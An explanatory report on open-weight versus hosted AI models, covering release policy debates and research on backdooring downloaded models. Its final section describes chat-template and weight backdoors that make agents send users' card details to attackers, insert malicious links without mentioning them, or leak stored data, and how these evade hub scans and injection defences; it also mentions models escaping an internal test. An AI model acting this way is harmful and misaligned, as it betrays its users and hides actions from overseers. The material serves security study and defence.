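# Can open AI models be turned against their users, and how open should they be?

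## Open-weight and hosted models, and three ways they can harm people

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model, run it on their own machines and change it. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on hosted models, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI let anyone download theirs. This difference determines who can alter a model, who can see what people do with it and who can switch it off. It is also behind two disputes, over whether someone can turn an open model against its users and how freely developers should publish such models.

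### What the weights are

A language model is a very long calculation. A program turns text into numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of other numbers, called weights, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicted what followed, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A later, much shorter round uses examples of good and bad answers to train the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

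In the finished file, the model's refusal to help with fraud is stored in the same numbers as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, rather than in a written rule. Anyone who has these numbers, called weights, therefore has everything the model can do, and can change any of it by training the model further, which engineers call fine-tuning. Tampering is also hard to spot, because nobody can yet read a trillion numbers and say with confidence how the model will behave.

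The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes seven levels of openness. The most closed models are those that outsiders cannot use at all. Next come models offered through chat apps and programming interfaces, some of which let customers fine-tune a model without holding its weights. More open still are models with downloadable weights, and the most open are those whose weights, training data and code anyone may use for any purpose. Companies and journalists often call everything downloadable "open source", usually wrongly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none supplied the information about training data that the definition requires. The report also describes a Swiss public consortium that did release a model's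 weights, data and training code together. With only the weights, outsiders can test a model's behaviour but cannot retrace how training produced it.

A provider can withdraw a hosted model in an afternoon, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back once people have copied them. A model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models, can delete the model's page. Bengio and colleagues count that as a real obstacle to casual misuse, though anyone determined will look for a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Open models are also harder to repair. The provider of a hosted model can replace a faulty version for every customer at once, while the developer of an open one can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

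Permanence also has advantages. A business that builds on a downloaded model knows that nobody else can suddenly change it or take it away. The business can also keep its data on its own computers.

### From the developer to the user

Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and office tasks, on 1 December 2026. It illustrates how many parties can handle a model. During training, only Amazon can change the weights directly, though anyone whose writing is in the training data has a small influence on the result.

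The next step is compression, which means rounding a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits to store. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 2.22 terabytes at sixteen bits each, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, a software directory entry that draws on Amazon's own documents. Amazon also supplies eight-bit and four-bit versions, the smallest of which takes up 626 gigabytes. Rounding makes a model cheaper to run and changes its behaviour a little. Amazon rounded Ergo's weights itself, but anyone with the files and a large enough computer can do the same, and hobbyists and small companies routinely do so for popular models.

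The same goes for fine-tuning. A hospital might train a model further on medical notes, and a games studio on its own scripts. Each result is a derivative, a modified copy with its own behaviour, and its maker can pass it on. Before sharing it, the maker usually repackages it by converting the files to suit a particular program, adding settings and a chat template (the small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads), and naming the bundle. Any of these parts can be changed.

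The bundle is then uploaded to a hub, which may host the original developer's version alongside smaller or specialised copies made by strangers. The hub's staff can scan and remove uploads, but they did not make them and mostly cannot vouch for them.

The last party is the operator, who runs the model. A company can run Ergo on its own machines with vLLM or SGLang, which Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, calls the most popular tools for doing so. The operator writes the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and decides which mailboxes and files it can reach. The operator may also be a cloud business that rents the model out, as Amazon does with Ergo. In that case the customer is effectively using a hosted model, even though its weights are open, and has to trust the operator about which copy is running.

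### Which safeguards travel with the download

Developers protect against misuse at two levels. Model-level safeguards are behaviours trained into the weights, mainly refusals. Service-level safeguards are the input and output filters, usage logs and account bans that a provider uses with a hosted model.

Only the model-level kind comes with the file. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the point that monitoring, filtering and banning all require control over access, so a developer cannot impose them on everyone once the weights are public. They do not vanish from the world. A bank that runs an open model for its staff can log and filter as strictly as OpenAI does. But each operator now chooses, and a criminal running a private copy will choose nothing. Labels that mark text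 or pictures as machine-made meet the same fate, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe. A provider can add them to everything that leaves its servers, and a person with a local copy can simply leave them out. (Some of those contributors work at Z.ai, which publishes leading open models itself.)

Refusal training remains in a model when its weights are released, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo it easily. Another approach is to leave out the dangerous knowledge. Moonshot AI says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The resulting gap in knowledge is also present in every copy of the weights. Experiments are needed to show how well either measure holds up against someone determined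 to reverse it.

### Three dangers

**Someone alters the model before it reaches the user.** A bookkeeper downloads a compressed copy of a well-known model to check suppliers' invoices. It works well, but the stranger who uploaded it had first trained it to approve any invoice from one particular company. Hidden behaviour like this, which stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears, is called a backdoor. The victim here is the bookkeeper, whose only mistake was trusting the download page.

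**Someone steers an unaltered model against the user.** A woman asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message contains a line telling the assistant to forward her bank statements, and it complies. An outsider has turned the model against her without altering it. The operator can do this more easily because it writes the model's standing instructions. A shop, for example, can tell its chat assistant to talk customers out of refunds. The maker can do it most easily, by training the model from the start to slant its answers on some subject, so even a model that nobody has altered since its release may work against the user.

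**Someone uses the model on other people.** A fraudster has a model write messages to a pensioner, posing as her grandson and asking for money urgently. She can be harmed even though she never chose to use AI. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, but say there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

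Hosted models can also be steered and misused. An email assistant can run on either type, shops write instructions for both, and fraudsters can open accounts with hosted services and keep them until the provider notices. Downloading makes the most obvious difference to the risk of alteration along the way, because the user of a hosted model gets the provider's own copy. But some hosted services run open models that their operators got from a hub, so their users can face this risk too. Studies of each danger therefore need to measure how much openness adds to a risk that partly exists without it.

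### Who makes the leading open models, and who uses them

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Moonshot has since moved ahead with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it offered as a hosted model on 23 October and opened for download on 4 November. Ergo, Amazon's first open-weight model, leads among the American ones. Amazon (2026) says customers had asked for models they could run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data.

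People use these models a great deal. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. That count leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it reflects price-conscious programmers more than the whole market. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), Fireworks, a single company that runs models for others, handles over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, about twice what passed through OpenAI's programming interface in late March. However, Mozilla found that open models end up in finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and blames poor tooling.

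Many people who can download an open-weight model can't run it. Even the smallest version of Ergo is far too big for a home computer. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the very largest open models is mainly a worry about well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning them takes serious hardware and skill. But that reassurance doesn't last long, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings. It found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the day's best models within a year or less.

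### How far behind they are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, with 323, was 177 days behind. A model's lag grows each day after its release, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

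There is little evidence that this gap is closing on general ability, though people often say it is. Estimates of the gap have gone up and down without a clear decline. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind this year. Epoch AI's average was about three months in October 2025 and four months for the period from January to May 2026.

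They may also overstate how good the open models are. On DeepSWE, a common programming benchmark, Amazon reports that both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo beat two leading hosted models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On software tasks from Amazon's own business, which the company had kept out of Ergo's training, Ergo scored 65.4 and Kimi 58.6, compared with 85.3 for Opus and 80.8 for Astra. Amazon had an incentive to make Ergo look good, so this unfavorable result is worth taking seriously. One plausible explanation is that open models do relatively better on the kinds of tests their developers have prepared for.

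In hacking, or "cyber", the lag is the time defenders have to find and fix weaknesses with the best hosted models before similar skill becomes available in open models, which no provider monitors. AISI estimated in July that this lag was four to seven months. On 70 short security tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In simulated company networks, where models had to carry out long attacks unaided, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking did narrow.

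Even then, it was uncertain whether the gap would keep narrowing. Two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made an unusually large jump in April, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would make a similar one. By September, one apparently had. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, could build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which sells hosted models and has an interest in the comparison. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, Barry places the same model six to seven months behind the leading hosted models. In a joint British and American government test reported by The Decoder,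 Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

The later figure suggests that defenders still had about half a year in October, and it gives no sign that the narrowing AISI saw has continued. It does not show that the gap widened again, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

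## The main views on how freely AI models should be released

People have argued about open weights for years. In July 2026 the argument moved into American politics, and the cause was one Chinese model. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July, with the weights to follow. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for web programming, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

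President Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese models should have to meet the same standards as American ones, though Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that the United States had no detailed standards for its own. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency considered Chinese distillation (training one model on another's answers) a form of theft. There were also reports that the administration might ban American businesses from using Chinese open models.

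On 24 July, 77 organisations published a letter defending open weights, by the count of PPC Land, a marketing news site. More than 250 have now signed, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic has not signed, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. Some critics accused the company of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. Amodei, its CEO, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never asked for a ban.

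This quarrel mixed up the question of how freely anyone should publish a very capable model with the question of what Americans should do about models from China. Answering one doesn't settle the other. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned jointly that American firms were coming to depend on Chinese open models. They compared the situation to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Yet their recommendations begin with building an American alternative. Republican Senator Jim Banks has likewise asked for incentives for American companies to develop open models, according to GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'*. Their complaint is mostly with Beijing rather than with open release. The three views below are about how freely models should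 be published, whoever publishes them.

### Release should stay free

The July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts, is the broadest statement of this view. Its signatories think AI faces the same choice between openness and tight control that software faced in the 1980s. Companies then believed that software would advance only under tight control, but the programmers who ignored them wrote open-source code that now supports most of the internet.

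The comparison between open weights and open-source software is weaker than it looks. Outsiders who read open-source code tend to make it safer, but nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. Open weights also let users remove the safety guardrails with minimal effort, as the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out. The case for free release therefore has to rest on more specific arguments, of which there are several.

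One argument for open release is that researchers can inspect a downloaded model, retrain it and see what breaks without anyone's permission. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. An example came that month, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped during an internal test of their hacking ability and carried out a hack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought this the most instructive event in the debate because it had nothing to do with open weights. The incident shows that keeping a model on company servers doesn't guarantee safety, but not that publishing the weights would have been any safer, and a provider can at least switch off a model it hosts.

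Open models also give users privacy and independence, because no provider can read the questions of someone running a model locally, raise the price or close the account. On June 12, the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). Washington has since reversed the order, but people who had done nothing wrong had lost a tool because of a foreign government's decision. The European Union responded by stressing digital sovereignty, as Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported. In an August letter published by Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), American senators told the administration that its unpredictable approach was strengthening the incentive to adopt Chinese open models.

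But a company that lacks the staff to run and maintain a large model itself has to hire a service to do it. Analysts at theCUBE Research observe that this makes the company dependent on an outside provider again, which it had meant to avoid.

The economic argument is that openness lowers prices. Any company with servers can sell an open model, whereas only the provider and its partners can sell a closed one. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains that when dozens of companies may sell the same model, the price is pushed down towards the cost of computing. The signatories also want businesses to be able to use cheap, specialised models for simple jobs and keep expensive ones for hard problems.

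Their argument about defence is more contentious. Attackers already use advanced AI, they write, so defenders need models of comparable strength to find and fix weaknesses, and many teams working openly will find more weaknesses than a few companies can. They also argue that concentrating the best models in a handful of firms creates single points of failure. Amodei disputes this in the statement on Anthropic's website. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. Biology worries him most because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while vaccinating a population takes years even when everything goes well. Both sides could be right about different fields, since a software company can send out a repair within hours of learning about a flaw, but no comparably fast fix exists for a new disease.

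National sovereignty is the argument for open release with the best data behind it. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, with data up to the end of 2025. Of the 50 projects building language models, 40 disclose their method, and 23 of those 40 started wholly or partly from someone else's open weights, most often Meta's Llama. Greece, Chile, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia have models built on Llama, and the United Arab Emirates built K2-Think on Alibaba's Qwen. Many of these countries could not have trained a comparable model from scratch, at least not soon.

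But they depend on companies that may stop publishing. Meta has said that its newer Muse Spark is not suitable for open release in its current form, and Chavez thinks Alibaba is also signalling a more closed approach. In October Beijing published draft export controls on AI. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in "A Closing Door on Open Weights?", took them as a sign that China's long embrace of open models might be ending. Catherine Thorbecke is less alarmed in her Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She argues that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply, but is not doing so now.

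A country that has downloaded Qwen can keep it but has no claim on next year's version, and an old model loses much of its value within a year or two. The Centre for Future Generations warns Europe that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. An essay in Lawfare compares free model weights to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese firms used to enter poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its own network. Sovereignty is therefore a good reason to want open models from several countries, but a much weaker reason to rely on any one source.

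Hedlin reaches the same conclusion as the signatories, though he grants most of what their opponents say about removable guardrails and the inability to recall released models. He thinks an American ban would be a big mistake because Chinese models would spread regardless, and because the United States, with an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and a lead in safety research, is the country most likely to invent safeguards that people can't remove. It could then share them, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Two countries that both publish leading open models would also find it easier to agree on common rules, because each would be giving up something comparable. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The free-market R Street Institute's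 *Model Panic* makes the related argument that fear of open AI is ceding ground to China.

Hedlin's plan needs an invention that no one has yet proven to work. Criminals will also choose whichever model is most useful and least guarded, so a safer American model won't stop them unless Chinese developers adopt the same safeguards. The sharing and the negotiation therefore matter more to his argument than the subsidy.

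Most of those who signed the letter would profit from cheap and plentiful models. Nvidia sells the chips, and companies such as Fireworks and Together AI rent out open models by the token. Many other signatories are software companies that buy a lot of AI and would like to pay less for it. One of them, DoorDash, is also one of the three companies that the House committees asked for documents in their investigation of Chinese models. OpenAI is an odder case because it earns its money from closed models, though it has published an open one. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios described it as Anthropic's ally in warning about powerful open models.

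China's government has its own reasons to favor openness. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, describes open weights as Beijing's hedge against American export bans on computing hardware. The House committees go further and call open release a strategy to make the world dependent on China.

### The most capable models should be withheld or licensed

Few prominent people want to ban all open weights. Hedlin mentions AI safety experts who expect a ban "before too long", but that is a prediction rather than a demand. The more common position is that the most capable models should stay on their makers' servers or be released only with a government's permission.

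Several bills in Congress could restrict open release. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Such a ban would also rule out publishing it. Senate negotiators have drafted a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Their proposal, described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), responded to hosted models that misbehaved. If it also covered copies on strangers' computers, no developer of an open model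 could comply.

Some companies already withhold models even though no law requires it. Meta withheld Muse Spark after an internal safety review in which the model crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers before safeguards were applied. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets vetted organisations use its hacking-capable models to find and fix security flaws but does not give them the weights, according to The Next Web.

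The argument for caution is that every decision to release a model is partly a guess about what it can do, and with open weights a wrong guess can't be reversed. CNAS applies this to where governments draw the line on release. Without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, they will misjudge some models, and a model that gets past a badly drawn line will spread around the world. If holding a model back for six months means losing some business, while publishing it too early does harm nobody can undo, waiting makes sense even when the danger is fairly unlikely.

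People who hold this view say safeguards make little difference because they can be removed. The House committees estimate that removing them from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The newest models are too large for most people to run, but that protects people only until someone with a data centre runs a copy without safeguards and sells access to it.

The moral argument for restricting release is about consent. A programmer who downloads a model accepts its faults and enjoys its benefits, but a pensioner who gets a fraudulent message from her "grandson", or a patient whose hospital records a gang has locked, did neither. Defenders of free release talk mainly about what users gain, such as lower prices, privacy and control. A person can value all of those and still doubt that users are entitled to them at the risk of harming somebody else. How much weight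 this deserves depends on the size of the risk, since societies let people own cars and kitchen knives, which also injure people who never chose them.

Hosted models also give governments more control in an emergency. In June, the government was worried enough to issue an order against Anthropic's models, and foreigners lost access. No official could have done that with a model already on thousands of private machines. Supporters of open weights cite the same order as a reason to distrust hosted services. Both readings are fair, because a government that can cut off access in a crisis can also do so in a trade dispute.

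Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of what withholding a model achieves. The company kept it from general release in the spring because of its skill at hacking, and the openly published GLM-5.3 reached a comparable level about five months later. Withholding gave vetted defenders time to act, but it did not stop the capability from becoming public, because a company in another country chose to publish its model. That is why supporters of this view want law rather than voluntary restraint, and why Hedlin thinks a purely American law would mostly give the market to China.

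A licensing requirement would raise a further problem in the United States, where a court might treat model weights as speech. Vagle (2026) considers that question unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, and argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections whether or not weights count as speech.

A company that withholds its model's weights may be acting cautiously, but it can also charge for every use of them. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which rules written in the name of safety could shield the biggest firms from competitors. The sponsors of the bills have no models to sell, but they legislate for one country, and parts of the American debate are plainly about keeping a lead. National advantage is also a concern in Beijing. In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce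 Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and that the options included a bar on public release. According to RANE, the officials also discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese AI technology a national security offence. A government that wants to keep valuable technology at home may therefore support the same rule as a campaigner who fears a catastrophe.

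### Openness should depend on tested risk

On the remaining view, "open or closed?" is the wrong thing to ask about models in general. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes that developers earn openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. They would publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Everyone else could be more relaxed about the many small models that pose little danger. (How such tiers would work in practice is a separate subject.)

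The think tank begins its case against a single rule by pointing out how much these models vary. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. Their makers also had different aims. One wanted a cheap, efficient small model, while another was openly trying to build AI that matches humans at everything. A law strict enough for the largest models would therefore be too burdensome for the smallest.

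The think tank argues against keeping the current system because companies now decide what to release by their own private standards. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 model as possibly giving serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time DeepSeek released, with few constraints, an updated R1 that outscored Opus 4 on a combined set of general benchmarks. This example is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model can be better at mathematics and programming without being better at biology, and the think tank concedes that the benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk measures. It also praises OpenAI for delaying an open model that year over safety concerns, but points out that nobody outside OpenAI could check the decision.

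Requiring a model to pass safety tests before release puts an awkward burden of proof on its developer. *Beyond the binary* argues that the lack of any widespread catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. That argument is reasonable for sudden, severe dangers, but a developer who must demonstrate safety in advance has to anticipate everything that strangers might later do to the model, including retraining it. *Beyond the binary* acknowledges that the industry has no common standard for judging this. Until one exists, the testing requirement could mean almost anything from a formality to an effective ban.

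Anthropic's July statement belongs with this view, despite what its critics say. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to include criminals or terrorists. He thinks open models may carry more risk, because their developers give up control of them. He proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment dangers (alignment dangers arise when a model pursues goals its makers did not intend). He also speaks favorably of industry proposals to exempt weaker models made by start-ups and universities. The test results should show whether openness adds danger.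 He adds that the plan would work only if China took part.

He also asks for tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, though these demands have little to do with openness. His larger fear is that an authoritarian state will have the most powerful AI, and he notes that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and never published.

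Applying the same test to open and closed models would restrict open models more. If two models show the same worrying skill at designing viruses, the provider of the hosted one can add safeguards to its service and release it anyway. The developer of the open one can't rely on such safeguards and may have to leave it unpublished. People who accept Amodei's premises will say this is correct because the open model is riskier, while those who suspect his motives will say the test conveniently favors closed models.

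There are fair reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's advice. Kai-Fu Lee, who has his own interest as founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the signature missing from the letter was more interesting than the ones on it. Mishcon de Reya observes that Anthropic sells to American government and defence customers, so its worry about AI in the wrong state's hands may be sound American policy but is "not a safety argument". But Amodei argued against a ban on Chinese models, even though it would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Commercial interest alone therefore doesn't explain the position well, although the chip controls and the action on distillation would also hold back rivals.

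The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also supports conditional openness, but as a way to get more models released. It complains that American companies publish open models too rarely and unpredictably for anyone to plan around. It proposes protecting the leading labs from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and security threats. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. OpenAI told Axios that it wants openness within a "national framework" for evaluating models, but had not explained how that would work.

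Beijing may be heading for something similar. In his July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against focusing only on the call for open source. Chinese regulation explicitly gives development and security equal emphasis, and as of August the government had not decided how to balance them. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs of tiered control. However, the Chinese state has the final say on which risks count, and these may differ from the risks that concern a European think tank.

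### Where the views part on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no experiment will settle how much risk to strangers is acceptable in exchange for a cheaper or more private model. But much of it persists because there is little evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that when the effects of open models are uncertain, people focus on the benefits or risks in the area they already care about most. For example, a researcher thinks of experiments, while a security official thinks of attacks. Answers to five factual questions would change at least some of their minds.

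- Can users trust a download? Control over a model is worth little if somebody altered the copy on its way. Should tampering prove common and hard to detect, much of the privacy and independence that supporters of free release promise would be an illusion.
- Are open models easier to steer against the people using them? The Manhattan Institute cites government tests in which DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than American ones. That might be a result of publishing the weights, or of how one Chinese company trained its models, and the two explanations call for different remedies.
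- Do safeguards last once the weights are public? Hedlin's plan depends on a yes. With a firm no, the choice for a truly dangerous model narrows to withholding it or accepting the danger.
- How much harm does release add? The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm beyond what people can already do with search engines, hosted models and the open models already in circulation. It could be small for fraud and large for biological weapons. It also shrinks with every comparable model that someone else publishes, which makes restraint by a single company look less useful over time.
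- Do the controls work? Monitoring, tests and licences all cost something, and they are worth having only if they stop more harm than they cause. A rule that binds careful American developers and leaves a determined criminal with last month's Chinese model would fail that test, and so would a safety evaluation that a model passes in the laboratory and fails after a weekend of retraining.

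## Can a downloaded model be altered to act against the person running it?

A downloaded model can be altered to act against the person running it. Researchers have built many such models in the laboratory, including one that sent its user's card details to a stranger while completing their shopping. The attacks security firms have caught outside the laboratory are cruder. Criminals mostly hid ordinary password-stealing software in the files accompanying a model, without altering the model itself.

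An attacker can put a backdoor in a downloadable model's weights by training the model further on examples that pair a chosen trigger with the behaviour they want.

They can also leave the weights untouched and edit the chat template so that it slips in an instruction the user never sees.

Attackers can also put malware in the rest of the download. Models often come with scripts that help load them, and some file formats can run code as soon as a program opens them. This malware attacks the computer directly, even if the model never runs.

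### Hidden instructions in the chat template

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* is the most thorough study of template tampering, by Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) at Fujitsu and Pillar Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack. In their scenario, an attacker downloads a model in GGUF, the usual single-file format for compressed models, edits the template and uploads the result to a hub. The attack works even though the attacker cannot change the weights, the training data or anything on the victim's computer. The victim later triggers the backdoor by typing an ordinary phrase common in their line of work.

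Without that phrase, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so a careful user could test the model for weeks and see nothing wrong.

The researchers tried this on 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each combination of original or altered template, with or without the trigger phrase. The untouched models answered 90% of the questions correctly on average. With the altered template and the trigger together, they answered 15% correctly. The altered template or the trigger alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

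The wrong answers were fluent and believable. For example, a model that had correctly said Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a priest now said a doctor. The models varied a good deal. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 got almost every question wrong, while the small Qwen3-4B still answered 68% correctly.

In another test, the hidden instruction was to put an attacker's link into the answers. The models did so 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the answer's formatting, and 67% when they had to encode it. No model produced the link without the trigger. Results were nearly the same across four popular programs for running models, including vLLM and SGLang, as expected, because the template is applied before the model starts.

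The researchers also tested agents, which can use tools and websites, because a wrong action is more alarming than a wrong answer. They ran a shopping agent on an altered copy of a Qwen model and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's invented name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three other runs, it never reached the checkout and sent nothing.

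A coding agent behaved similarly. When a developer used the trigger phrase, the agent did the requested work but also inserted a link to the attacker's code in the web application. It did not mention the link when describing its changes. When someone opened the application, the code stole login data that gave access to the developer's workspace.

These demonstrations involved only a handful of runs, so the researchers added 3,868 episodes (each one attempt at one task) on two standard test sets for agents. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered episodes with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate stayed below 1%. On Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with Mistral but only 34% with GPT-OSS, which had picked the attacker's tool 17% of the time before any tampering.

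Qwen's low score is not very reassuring. The model often failed to carry out the hidden instruction because it ran out of tokens while reasoning or focused on the user's task, and the researchers saw no sign that it was refusing.

The test sets come with defences against agent hijacking, in which somebody plants instructions in the emails or pages that an agent reads. These defences treat outside content as untrusted, but the template puts its instruction among the operator's own, which they don't check. Most made no real difference. One cut the attack's success rate with Mistral from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

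All these models are small by current standards, and none in the agent tests on the two benchmarks had more than 20 billion weights. Fogel and colleagues expect better models to be more vulnerable, because those that followed instructions most faithfully were also the easiest to turn against their users, but they acknowledge that this is a correlation. A stronger model might also be better at noticing that an instruction to steal card numbers is odd, and the study didn't test any model close to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

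The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and none of its automated scans flagged them. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, but an altered template contains only text and the same simple logic that legitimate templates use. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for deciding which downloads to trust.

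### Hidden behaviour in the weights

Altering the weights takes only a little training. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) planted backdoors in six open models of 3 to 15 billion weights using 2,000 short examples and a rented graphics processor. They trained the equivalent of less than 0.4% of each model's weights.

A backdoor in the weights is harder to remove than one in a template. Replacing a bad template with the developer's original fixes the problem completely, but nobody can simply cut a behaviour out of a model's billions of weights. Retraining the model on good behaviour may not remove the backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately backdoored models, then found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi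 and colleagues, 2026) recounts that training those models against inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour even made the backdoors harder to detect.

Recent studies have shifted their focus from harmful text produced by models to harmful actions taken by agents. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained an agent to react to combinations of words typical of a particular group of users. When those words came up, the agent collected what it had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker's server, disguised as a routine web lookup. The server could then reply with suggestions that led the agent to ask the user for more information.

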